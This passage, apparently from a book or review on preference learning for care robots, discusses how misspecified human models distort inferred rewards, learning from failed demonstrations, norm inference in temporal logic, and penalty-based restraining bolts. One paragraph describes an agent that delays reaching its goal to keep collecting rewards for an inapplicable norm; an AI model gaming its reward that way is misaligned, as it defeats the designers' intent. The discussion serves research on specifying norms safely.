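Designers could tolerate a slightly wrong model of people if it led only to a slightly wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate tested mathematically whether it does, and the results were discouraging. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the functions rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are almost unrelated.

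A wrong β on its own causes no error on this scale, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the discount rate γ is wrong by any amount, nobody can guarantee that the learned reward function will be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

A reward function can contain large amounts that cancel at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a nurse's reward function gives 1,000 points for entering a corridor and takes away 1,010.10 at the next step. At γ = 0.99, the loss counts as 0.99 × 1,010.10 = 1,000, so she has no reason to enter the corridor or to avoid it. At γ = 0.98, the loss counts as only 989.90, and entering is worth 10.10. A robot that assumes 0.99 when her rate is 0.98 would therefore conclude that she has no reason to enter, when she has a strong one. With an error of 0.001 instead of 0.01, amounts ten times larger would have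 the same effect.

Beliefs about the results of actions cause similar trouble. If a safe delivery is worth 1 point and a spill −9, an attempt is worth zero on average when the robot spills 10% of the glasses. If it spills 9%, an attempt is worth 0.1 points on average, or 100 if both values are multiplied by 1,000.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the preference a robot infers. At β = 1, a patient who values the left cup 0.01 points more than the right takes it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. A robot that has watched a patient for a few weeks could easily mistake one preference for the other.

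These are worst cases, since nobody values entering a corridor at 1,000 points and then regrets it by 1,010.10 points a moment later. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single odd pair of reward functions counts as a failure under their definition, and that designers might avoid some of these failures by excluding such functions, provided they don't exclude the true one. A robot that gets a 0.01-point preference backwards also does little harm if the patient cares that little. But a patient who chooses almost at random may care a great deal and be confused.

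Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too constructed cases in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inference, but only by having the imagined person behave oddly in exactly the situations that the robot observed. Under a further condition, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

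The model's error is the average difference between the action probabilities it predicts and the person's real ones, over the states she visits. The number c describes how quickly the fit worsens as the reward function moves away from the best one. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the reward's error. The condition is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

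Several simulations tested the prediction. In one, a simulated person moved around a grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, and she underestimated this risk. In another, she cared too much about immediate rewards. In both, small errors in the robot's model led to small errors in the reward it inferred.

They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's location from how they played. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the robot models of them ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The robot located the pad better when the model matched the players more closely, and small errors in the model did not cause disastrous errors in the inferred location.

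This is good evidence that better models of people help, but the robot had only one number to learn. A care robot that learned about noise, privacy and embarrassment together could explain the same behaviour in many more ways. Skalse and Abate also object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely available. They further object that it measures error by the numbers in the reward function rather than by how the function ranks policies. Two functions with nearly identical numbers can rank all policies in opposite orders.

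### Modelling people's mistakes

Supporters of preference learning can reply that psychologists know a lot about the mistakes people make, so robots should use that knowledge. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes several attempts to do this. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to what is immediate. On Monday, such a patient sincerely plans to practise walking the next day, but when Tuesday comes he puts it off. A robot with the standard model may conclude that he doesn't want to walk, while one with the hyperbolic model can recognise that he does and is procrastinating. Singh and colleagues modelled people who are unusually cautious or reckless about risk.

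Chan and colleagues found that a robot can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows what the bias is. For example, a perfectly rational nurse takes the quiet route whether noise bothers her slightly or greatly, so the robot cannot tell from her choices how much she minds it. But Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

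Ghosal and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by measuring β while people pursue a goal the researchers set. In simulations, using the measured β improved later inferences even when the simulated person had systematic biases that the noisy-choice model doesn't describe. They also found that comparisons can teach a robot more than demonstrations when people choose very badly. Still, calibration works only if people pursue an assigned goal in much the same way as their own, and a patient who stacks blocks carefully for a researcher may be careless with his breakfast.

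More recent work gives robots more detailed models of how people plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that people look only a few steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. Its method trains several planners that share one reward function. Each planner counts rewards directly for a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate of later rewards. A neural network then sets the weight of each planner in the current state.

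They tested it on 52 people who played a street-crossing game and 47 who played a driving game. In episodes it had not trained on, its most likely prediction matched the player's action 64.7% of the time in the crossing game, compared with 54.9% for a standard method. In the driving game, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Yet the reward function it learned was consistent with the one the standard method had found. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from a better account of how people plan, and is little evidence of whether either method had correctly identified what the players wanted.

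Experiments in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) showed that standard IRL can fail to capture the behaviour of people with limited attention. A nurse who walks past a call button on the floor may not have seen it. She may also have seen something that the robot has not. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that healthcare records often omit information that staff had at the time, which can make good decisions look bad. If a nurse withholds a drink because the patient looks about to vomit, but the record mentions only the drink, she appears to be neglecting him. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make her actions look optimal. If that change is small, a designer has reason to suspect a gap in the record before concluding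 that the nurse has strange priorities.

Two further papers describe weaknesses in the models of human behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that assign one level of rationality to all the answers people give in a situation, because they discount the sensible answers along with the biased ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of people who act suboptimally assume a fixed policy, so they don't cover people who are still learning what they like.

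Models of human bias make robots' assumptions about people more realistic, which may be enough for ordinary tasks. But they still require assumptions, and each added bias gives the robot another way to explain an action. If a patient refuses his lunch, a robot that considers impatience, inattention and fear of choking can recognize more of his possible reasons, but it can also use any of them to explain away a plain refusal.

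### What a failed attempt adds

The Lunar Lander players were trying to reach the pad when they crashed. A robot that assumed they were expert pilots would tend to infer that the pad was closer to the crash site than it really was. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about economists who infer preferences directly from choices: people can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

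An attempt can nevertheless be very informative. Suppose a patient reaches for his glass and his hand drops. If he is thirsty, he reaches 80% of the time, and half of his reaches fail. If he is not thirsty, he reaches 10% of the time and never drinks. The robot initially assigns a 50% probability to his being thirsty.

- If it records only that he did not drink, the chance of this is 60% if he is thirsty and 100% if he is not. Its estimate that he is thirsty falls from 50% to 37.5%.
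- If it records the reach as well, the chance of a failed reach is 40% if he is thirsty and 10% if he is not. Its estimate rises to 80%.

When a man reaches for a glass but fails to grip it, a robot that counts the attempt will take this as evidence that he wants the glass, while one that counts only the outcome will take it as evidence that he doesn't. To count the attempt, the robot must recognise the movement as a reach for the glass and know how often his grip fails.

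Very young children can make this kind of inference. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff studied four groups of ten 18-month-olds, using five simple objects, such as a small dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled its ends. One group saw an adult pull it apart. Another only saw him try and fail, with his hand slipping off one end. Two control groups saw neither.

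When the children got the objects themselves, those who had seen only failures completed about four of the five acts on average, instead of copying the way the adult's hand had slipped. They did as well as the children who had seen the adult succeed, and far better than the control groups.

In Meltzoff's second experiment, children watched either a person or a mechanical device make similar slipping movements on the dumbbell. About 60% of the children who watched the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that the children understood the person as trying to do something.

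Other psychologists doubt that the first experiment shows so much. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) argued that children could tell what to do from the objects themselves, and found that they often completed the acts after only seeing the parts of a toy close together. This might help a robot, because cups, doors and buttons have obvious uses from which it could guess what an unfinished movement was for. But the guess will be worst when somebody wants to use an object in an unusual way, as when a patient reaches for a cup to catch a spider.

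### Learning from demonstrations that went wrong

Roboticists have used failure in a rather different way, as an example of what to avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, give the robot two sets of demonstrations, labelled as successes and failures. It looks for a reward function whose policy resembles the successes and differs from the failures. Each feature receives the sum of two weights. Training adjusts the first until the robot's behaviour matches the successes, while the second is

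weight from failures = (feature in the robot's behaviour − feature in the failures) / λ

where λ controls how much the failures count.

Suppose the nurse shows the robot how to bring a glass to a patient's hand. One feature is 1 if the glass reaches his hand, and the other is 1 if water spills on the blanket. Successful demonstrations score 1 for reaching the hand and 0 for spilling, while failed ones score 1 for both. Once the robot's behaviour matches the successes, the failures contribute (1 − 1)/λ = 0 to the weight on reaching the hand and (0 − 1)/λ to the weight on spilling, which is −0.5 when λ = 2. The robot therefore learns to avoid spills but not to avoid the patient's hand, although the glass reached his hand in every failure.

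The researchers found, with simulated and real robot data, that their method learned faster and generalised better than a standard one, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. But the method depends on having some successes. If the robot has only the failures, and currently brings the glass to the patient's hand in 60% of its attempts, the failures contribute (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2 to the weight on reaching his hand, with no successes to offset them. The robot would learn to keep the glass away from him. Meltzoff's children also saw only failures but drew the opposite conclusion, because they treated the failure as evidence of what the adult was trying to do.

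In *Donut As I Do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) train a robot using only failed demonstrations. The robot keeps to what the demonstrations have in common and tries new movements where they differ. If one throw of a ball falls short and another goes too far, for example, the robot might try a throw between the two. Someone must still tell it whether the new throw succeeded, so it learns how to reach a goal without working out what the goal is. Both methods also need a person to label demonstrations as failures, and patients don't provide that label when their hands drop.

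### Inferring a goal from a bad plan

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) came closer to what the children did. In one of its tasks, someone moves through a maze of locked doors to collect a gem. She uses her only key on the nearest door, not realising that she needs more keys to get to the gem she wants, and can then no longer reach it.

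A robot with the noisy-choice model would be misled. Wasting the key has a very low value for someone who wants that gem, so the model treats the mistake as evidence that she wanted a different one. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues instead assume that people plan only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Their program works as follows:

1. It considers many guesses at once, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it.
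2. It makes the partial plans with a limited and slightly random search, so some of them contain the mistakes that a hurried person would make.
3. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action.
4. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of what the program has worked out, which saves a great deal of computation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wants the blue gem and plans perfectly would waste the key on that door 1% of the time, while someone who wants the red gem would open it 5% of the time. A robot that at first thought both goals equally likely would put the chance that she wants the blue gem at 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. If people who want the blue gem but plan only a few steps ahead waste the key 30% of the time, the chance becomes 30/(30 + 5), or about 86%. The robot could then bring her another key.

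In the researchers' experiments, the program inferred goals more accurately than IRL methods based on noisy choice, including when people failed or had to turn back. A care robot might use the same approach with a patient who spends all his strength pulling back the curtain and then cannot reach his glass. The robot would need a list of his possible goals and a good idea of how far ahead he plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because the robot's inference about his goal depends on assumptions about how he plans.

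### Why a hand might stop

A patient reaches for a glass on his neighbour's table and stops halfway. His arm may have given out, in which case he still wants the water, or he may have changed his mind, or he may have remembered whose glass it is. A robot that completed the movement for him would help in the first case, annoy him in the second, and in the third do what he had decided not to do.

The third case is a particular problem for a reward function. If the robot treats the stop as a choice, it will infer that he doesn't much want a drink. But he may be very thirsty and also think that he shouldn't take other people's water. The robot would have a reason to bring him a glass of his own only if it kept the want and the norm separate.

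A person's next action may help show whether he failed or changed his mind. Someone whose arm has failed often tries again or looks for help, while someone who has changed his mind turns to something else. Neither sign is reliable, since a tired man may give up at once even if he still wants the same thing. The robot can sometimes act without knowing which explanation is right, by choosing an action that suits all of them. Offering him his own water helps if he is thirsty and does little harm if he is not.

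The robot could also ask the patient, but a question can mislead him about what the robot knows. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied robots that learn by showing people two motions and asking which they prefer. Questions chosen only to give the robot the most information revealed no more to people about what it had learned than random questions did. If the robot asks the patient whether it should pass him the neighbour's glass, he may reasonably think that it doesn't know whose glass it is or sees nothing wrong with taking it.

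Some attempts should not succeed. If a visitor pulls at a patient's locker and the door sticks, a robot that correctly infers what he wants may help him steal. The children in Meltzoff's study did not face this problem, because nobody minded if they pulled the toys apart.

### Forbidden or merely pointless

Actions that nobody attempts are even harder to interpret. Suppose a nurse passes a treatment room 20 times during her night shifts and never goes in. She may not be allowed in, or she may not need anything there.

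Suppose she would never enter if the ward forbade it, and that otherwise she would lose 3 points in time and effort by making a pointless visit. With β = 1, she would make that mistake about 4.7% of the time, so she would have about a 38% chance of staying out on all 20 occasions. A robot that was 50% sure at the start that the room is off limits would now be about 73% sure. With β = 3, she would almost never go in by mistake, and the robot would stay at about 50%. Its belief about the rule depends on how careful it thinks she is, although β has nothing to do with what the ward permits.

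If a nurse never enters the treatment room at night, a rule may forbid it or she may have no reason to go in. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has trouble telling these apart because a low reward for entering could represent either explanation. Norm inference has the same problem. A program that looks for rules consistent with her behaviour will find "never enter the treatment room at night", but also "never put a pillow in the sink" and "never walk round the bed twice". She has never broken any of these rules, but most of them only describe things she had no reason to do.

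A robot can make the same mistake about obligations. If a nurse always takes the shortest way from the medicine cupboard to the beds, the ward may require it or she may want to save time. A robot that mistook her wish to save time for an obligation might refuse to go round a visitor's chair.

Tan and colleagues, like Sarathy and colleagues, partly avoided this problem by giving their systems people's explicit judgements about what was allowed. A robot that only watches must determine whether the nurse's goals already explain her behaviour, because if they do, that behaviour is poor evidence of a norm. To do this, it must estimate her goals, which is the task of IRL, but IRL will misjudge them if it treats a rule she follows as something she wants. A robot that uses explicit norms therefore still needs a model of what people want, and it must infer the norms and the goals together.

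The most useful evidence comes when following a norm would put her at a disadvantage. Suppose walking through the treatment room would save her time worth 2 points, and she goes round it anyway. With β = 1, someone free to use the shortcut would ignore it about 12% of the time, and would ignore it five times in a row with a probability of about 1 in 40,000. If she goes round five times, it is no longer plausible that she simply had no reason to go in.

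That still does not prove there is a rule. The floor may be wet, or she may dislike the smell, and the robot may have no record of either. If other nurses also avoid the room, a personal dislike becomes less likely, but a wet floor does not. The robot could ask her why she avoids it. It would have to assume that she answers truthfully, but that is usually safer than assuming any particular value of β.

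## Whether a reward function can express a norm

Suppose the robot asks the nurse why she avoids the treatment room, and she says that nobody may enter it between the evening medicine round and the morning. An engineer could store this as a written rule or as a penalty in the robot's reward function. Critics of preference learning claim that reward functions cannot express some norms about the order of events. Unlike most of the dispute, this claim is mathematical and can be checked.

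### Visiting two patients in turn

Arnold and colleagues support the claim with an example that has only three states. They describe it in letters, but it fits a robot that must visit two patients alternately. The robot can be at the first bed, in the corridor or at the second bed. From either bed it can only go to the corridor, and from the corridor it can go to either bed. Two norms apply:

- After p, the robot must bring about q and then r. (After the first bed, it goes to the corridor and then to the second bed.)
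- After s, it must bring about q and then not r. (After the second bed, it goes to the corridor and then not to the second bed.)

Here p is true at the first bed, q in the corridor, and both r and s at the second bed. Which way the robot should turn in the corridor depends on which bed it has just left. The state doesn't include that information, so any policy must treat both cases alike.

Arnold and colleagues write that every such policy breaks the norms half the time. But a robot that always makes the same turn breaks them on every visit to the corridor except, at most, the first. Suppose it starts at the first bed. If it always turns towards the second bed, its first turn is right, but from then on it keeps leaving the second bed and going straight back, which is wrong every time. If it always turns towards the first bed, it is wrong from the start.

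A robot that chooses at random can do better. If it goes to the second bed with probability x, then in the long run its share of wrong turns is

x² + (1 − x)²

The failure rate is 58% at x = 0.7 and falls to its minimum of 50% at x = 0.5, so it is usually higher than half.

Changing the rewards does not help. In four steps, a robot that alternates makes the same moves as one trip from the first bed to the corridor and back, plus one trip from the second bed to the corridor and back. If the first trip earns 4 points and the second earns 6, alternating earns 10 points in four steps, while going back and forth to the second bed earns 12. If both trips earn the same, alternating is no better than neglecting one patient altogether. Whatever the rewards are, visiting both patients never comes out ahead. (This ignores discounting, but Arnold and colleagues rely on a general theorem that covers it: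 in an MDP, some policy that looks only at the current state is always among the best.)

Their conclusion is therefore correct for these three states, but it is reversed if the state also records which bed the robot left last. The corridor then becomes two states, and a reward of 1 for each turn towards the other bed produces the right behaviour. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting" because it separates states that differ only in morally relevant history. They object that IRL does not split the states itself, so what the robot should remember must be specified some other way.

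### The consent experiment

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the claim with their care robot, which should give care if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. He cannot do both at once, so the three yes-or-no facts that describe the state have only six possible combinations. A planner given the norm demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps. An IRL program then inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, and the researchers ran the resulting policy for another 30 runs. They ran 500 such trials, and in every one the robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps.

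Kasenberg and colleagues explain this by the missing memory. The right action depends on the last signal, which the state contains only at the moment the patient gives it. However, their state also contains the robot's own last action, and this can serve as the memory:

| Robot's last action | Signal now | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Consent given | Care |
| Care | None | Care |
| Care | Consent withdrawn | No care |
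| No care | Consent given | Care |
| No care | None | No care |
| No care | Consent withdrawn | No care |

A robot that follows the table obeys a signal when there is one and otherwise repeats its previous action. From the first signal on, it never breaks the norm. The table is an ordinary policy over the six states. If a reward function gives 1 point for the right action in each row and 0 for the wrong one, only this policy earns a point at every step. A reward function can therefore express the consent norm in this model.

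The experiment probably failed for a different reason. The researchers gave the IRL program one feature for each state, which suggests that the reward it learned depended only on the state and not on the action. Such a reward cannot produce the table. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records that it has just given care. The patient's next signal does not depend on what the robot does. Giving care is therefore best in all six states if having just given it is worth more on average than not having given it, and withholding care is best in all six if it is worth less. Either way, the robot always does the same thing and is wrong in about half of all steps. A 30-step run contains only about six signals, so the exact share would vary from trial to trial, much as the researchers observed.

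This explanation rests on a calculation from the published set-up, not on a reported finding. Rerunning the experiment with rewards for actions as well as states would test it.

The robot still needs memory. If the last action is removed from the state, the robot can identify the right action only in the 20% of steps that contain a signal. In the other 80% it has to guess and is right half the time, so the best policy errs in 40% of steps. But the last action is an unreliable form of memory. If someone interrupts the robot for a single step while consent stands, it will repeat its own inaction and withhold care for another four steps on average before a new signal corrects it.

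### Adding the history to the state

The obvious objection to both examples is that whatever is missing can be added to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues expected this and replied that the objection requires one of three assumptions.

The designers might know in advance which parts of the history will matter, but according to Kasenberg and colleagues, knowing that is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", so the robot would not need IRL. The state could instead contain everything that has happened, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice, and nothing it learned in one state would apply directly to another. Or the robot could work out what to remember while it learns the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that this would work, but point out that their own method already does it. They add that a neural network with an internal memory might do it too, although people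 would find that memory hard to read.

The first reply is slightly too strong. A designer can expect consent to matter without knowing exactly what the ward requires. She might have the robot store each patient's latest answers about care, privacy and visitors, and let it learn how to use them. This would cover much of ordinary nursing, but not a norm she had never thought of, such as a family's wish that nobody move the flowers until the grandson has visited.

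*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) adds a "reputation" between 0 and 1 to the robot's state. The reputation falls when the robot breaks a norm and recovers while the robot behaves well. A lower reputation makes rewards smaller and losses larger. At a reputation of 0.5, a reward of 10 becomes 5, and a loss of 10 becomes 15.

In one of their examples, a robot can reach a goal worth 100 points by cutting across a lawn, which breaks a social norm. If its reputation takes four steps of good behaviour to recover, the short cut is still worth about 86 points. If recovery takes five steps, the robot reaches the goal with its reputation only partly restored, and the short cut is worth about 15. Storing reputation as a single number in the state lets past conduct affect present rewards. But the norms list the acceptable actions for each current situation. The reputation shows that the robot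 has broken some norm but not which bed it has just left, so the two-patient problem would remain.

### Finding the rule and the memory together

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer norm inference. Their program searches for rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X means "at the next step", G "now and always", F "now or at some later time", and U "until". The consent norm becomes

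G( (consentGiven → (X careGiven U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → (¬X careGiven U consentGiven)) )

In words, whenever the patient gives consent, the robot provides care until he withdraws it, and whenever he withdraws consent, the robot provides none until he gives it again. The X is there because the state records care one step after the robot gives it.

In standard LTL, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. The formula is therefore false for a patient who consents once and never changes his mind, however well the robot treats him. The simulated patient always changes his mind eventually, but a real patient on a ward might not, so the designer would need a weaker "until" that doesn't require B to happen.

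The program evaluates a candidate rule as follows:

1. It translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that moves from one internal state to another as events occur. For the consent norm, the automaton needs to remember little more than whether consent currently stands.
2. It pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. In this larger model, called the product MDP, the current state contains everything the rule requires.
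3. It measures how badly the observed behaviour breaks the rule, by finding the smallest number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest to comply. Later steps count for less.
4. It subtracts the same measure for a robot that acts at random. The lower the result, the better the rule explains the behaviour.

The search itself uses genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate rules. It keeps those that explain the behaviour well for their length.

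Step 4 filters out many empty rules. Suppose a nurse breaks "stay outside until he calls" once in a long record, and a robot acting at random would break it six times. Ignoring discounting, the rule scores 1 − 6 = −5, where lower is better. "Either go in or stay out" scores 0, because nobody can break it. "Never put a pillow in the sink" also scores close to 0, because a robot acting at random would rarely do so. Step 4 is less helpful with an unused treatment room. A robot acting at random would often go in, so "never enter" scores well even if the nurse just had nothing to do there.

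Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task. Norm inference could find the consent norm in principle, but they expected the search to take a long time because the norm's formula is complex. Their experiment therefore shows that one IRL program failed on the task, but not that norm inference would succeed.

Kasenberg and colleagues also tested norm inference on behaviour that followed no norm. A simulated agent moved around a grid of 16 cells, each with a randomly drawn reward, and went in an unintended direction 20% of the time. A program inferred rules from the agent's behaviour, and a second agent then followed them. In many of the 50 trials, the second agent earned nearly as much reward as the first. They take this as a sign that looking for norms can be useful even when the observed agent is only maximising reward. The result is also a reason for caution, because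 the program inferred norms where none existed.

The product MDP also narrows the gap between the two sides. Once the automaton is part of the state, the robot chooses actions by minimising a total violation cost, which is the same as maximising a reward equal to the negative of that cost. Norm inference still uses numbers, but its advantage is that it finds the rule and the memory the rule requires at the same time.

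### Rewards that come with a memory

Other researchers have built the memory into the reward with a reward machine, an automaton whose current state determines which rewards apply. The consent norm needs two states, one that gives a point for care while consent stands and one that gives a point for withholding care after the patient withdraws consent. For the two patients, the machine would store the last bed.

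Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, suggest using reward machines to switch a robot between the norms of different contexts. They note that a robot can learn a reward machine, and that the machine can represent a norm about the past as long as a regular language can describe the relevant history. Roughly, this means that someone could check whether the robot had complied while remembering only a fixed amount of information. A reward machine can therefore represent "Knock before every visit", but not "Return exactly as many towels as you took" if the number of towels is unlimited, because a fixed set of internal states can't keep an unlimited count. Hospitals have few norms that require unlimited counting, and a limit of 50 towels would let a reward machine represent this one.

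Adding memory, however, makes the model larger, because each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. A ward model with 1,000 situations and ten norms, each needing two memory states, could have 1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000 states. Many of these may never occur, but the robot still has far more to learn than before.

### What a reward cannot express even without a memory problem

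David Abel and Michael Littman, who had helped to propose the hidden-state model of ethics in 2016, later asked the question in general terms. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and tries to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, using only a reward function. They consider three ways in which Alice might think of the task:

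- She has a set of acceptable policies.
- She ranks some policies above others.
- She ranks some trajectories above others.

Many tasks of each kind have a suitable reward function. But the researchers proved that each kind also includes tasks for which, in some environments, no reward function over the current state and action works. They also provided algorithms that take an environment and a task and either construct a suitable reward function or report that none exists. The algorithms run in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. A designer could use them to check a norm before training, but only if she could already say which policies comply with it.

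One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and all but one of the four policies are acceptable. Suppose a robot passes two beds each night and can leave each lamp on or switch it off. It may do anything except switch off both, so that staff can always see. The state at the second bed does not record what the robot did at the first. For the three acceptable policies to earn the same total reward, switching off either lamp alone must not change the total. But then switching off both does not change it either, so the forbidden policy earns as much as the others.

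Alice could instead take away 1 point for each lamp switched off. The totals are then:

| First lamp | Second lamp | Acceptable? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Yes | 0 |
| Off | On | Yes | −1 |
| On | Off | Yes | −1 |
| Off | Off | No | −2 |

Every acceptable policy now earns more reward than the forbidden one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues count this as a looser way of expressing the task. A robot trained on this reward would comply, but it would leave both lamps on every night, even though the ward allows it to switch one off. A reward can more easily enforce a prohibition like this one than represent the choices it leaves open.

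*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers a partial remedy by proving that several reward functions used together can pick out any given set of deterministic policies. The lamp norm specifies such a set. But a deterministic policy here chooses a single action for each current state, so extra rewards would not help a robot that has forgotten which patient it visited last.

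*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two policies that differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward function can make one worth more than the other, because both collect the same rewards. For instance, two robots might never leave the ward, but only one would raise the alarm if it found a fire in the basement. Most people would call that one the better robot. This bears on Arnold and colleagues' argument that people judge an agent partly by what it would have done in other circumstances. Giving the robots a better memory does not help here. The problem has limited practical importance because designers can put simulated robots in a burning basement during training, though they have to think of that situation first.

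### Penalties for breaking norms

Engineers have been turning written norms into rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues developed the restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, to keep learning agents safe. It is a set of formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), each with its own reward. Whenever the agent satisfies a formula, it gets that reward in addition to its task reward.

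Reward functions express conditional norms badly. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a car earns the reward whenever there are no pedestrians. It may then learn to put off reaching its destination so that it can keep collecting rewards for a norm that does not apply. The researchers found situations in which, whatever rewards they chose, an agent would either ignore the norms or delay in this way.

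Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Malle, Rosen and colleagues had refused to reward norm-following for a similar reason. The robot's total reward at each step is then

R′ = R − r₁V₁ − r₂V₂ − …

where R is the reward for the task, V₁ is 1 if the robot breaks the first norm at that step and 0 otherwise, and r₁ is the penalty for breaking it. An automaton for each norm watches for violations, and its memory becomes part of the state.

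Penalties also suit norms about what to do after breaking another norm, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a robot should not enter a patient's cubicle uninvited, but if it does, it should leave at once. A plain LTL rule such as "never enter uninvited" becomes false when the robot enters and stays false whatever it does next. With separate penalties for entering and for staying, a robot that stays incurs a larger total penalty than one that leaves.

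The designers still had to find the right penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan let designers rank the norms instead. A program finds every policy that would be best under some set of penalties, picks the one that fits the ranking, and computes the smallest penalties that make that policy the best. The researchers proved that a robot that behaves optimally under these penalties will break the highest-ranked norm as little as possible, then the second as little as possible given the first, and so on. Violations are measured by their expected number, with later ones counting for less.

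The test was a simple game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. One norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset, and a lower-ranked norm forbids entering dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed that area but went around a second one, even though crossing it would have brought more goods.

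Meeting the deadline was the more important norm, but the computed penalty for missing it was 15.5, compared with 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant probably needed less of a penalty to make it reach the market because it gets paid there. A person who looked only at the penalties would rank the norms backwards, which is a good reason to keep the written norms and their order alongside the reward function.

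This is strong evidence that a reward function can express norms about time, exceptions and priorities if somebody first writes the norms down and adds their automata to the state. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work on a ward, because computing the penalties for two norms in this small game took about two and a half hours, and the computation takes much longer as the number of states grows.

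### Approximate penalties in a larger game

Strict ranking has the same drawback as the strict priority that kept a robot from ever delivering water. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) note in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that strict ranking would keep a self-driving car in the garage to avoid collisions, so they let a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a tiny loss on a higher-ranked one. They also use neural networks to handle more states, and look for suitable penalties by training many agents with different penalties and scoring the results.

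One test used Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase it. Under a "vegan" norm, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Under a conflicting norm with higher priority, it must eat one before its score reaches 100. The best behaviour is therefore to eat exactly one ghost, early on.

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which it missed the deadline |
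|---|---|---|
| No norms | 3.64 | 73% |
| Vegan norm only | 0.005 | Not required |
| Both norms | 1.03 | 3.6% |

These figures come from agents trained with one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. With another, deep Q-networks, agents given both norms missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%, compared with 82% under proximal policy optimisation. A robot may therefore fail to learn a norm even when its reward function expresses it. When the agents had to learn from images of the game, training on the conflicting norms failed altogether. The researchers blame the delay between passing up a ghost and being punished for it.

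In all these tests, the program also received correct labels for events, such as Pac-Man eating a ghost. A care robot would have to recognise for itself that a patient had withdrawn consent. Neufeld and colleagues warn that, with wrong labels, the robot would be punished for things it had not done and go unpunished for some real violations.

### Learning obligations in a supermarket

Restraining bolts also don't specify where the norms come from. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes an algorithm that works with existing methods to extract norms, and possible exceptions to them, from observations. Scheutz and Little use a much simpler rule. If the robot has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory, and if it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any other action as forbidden until it learns otherwise.

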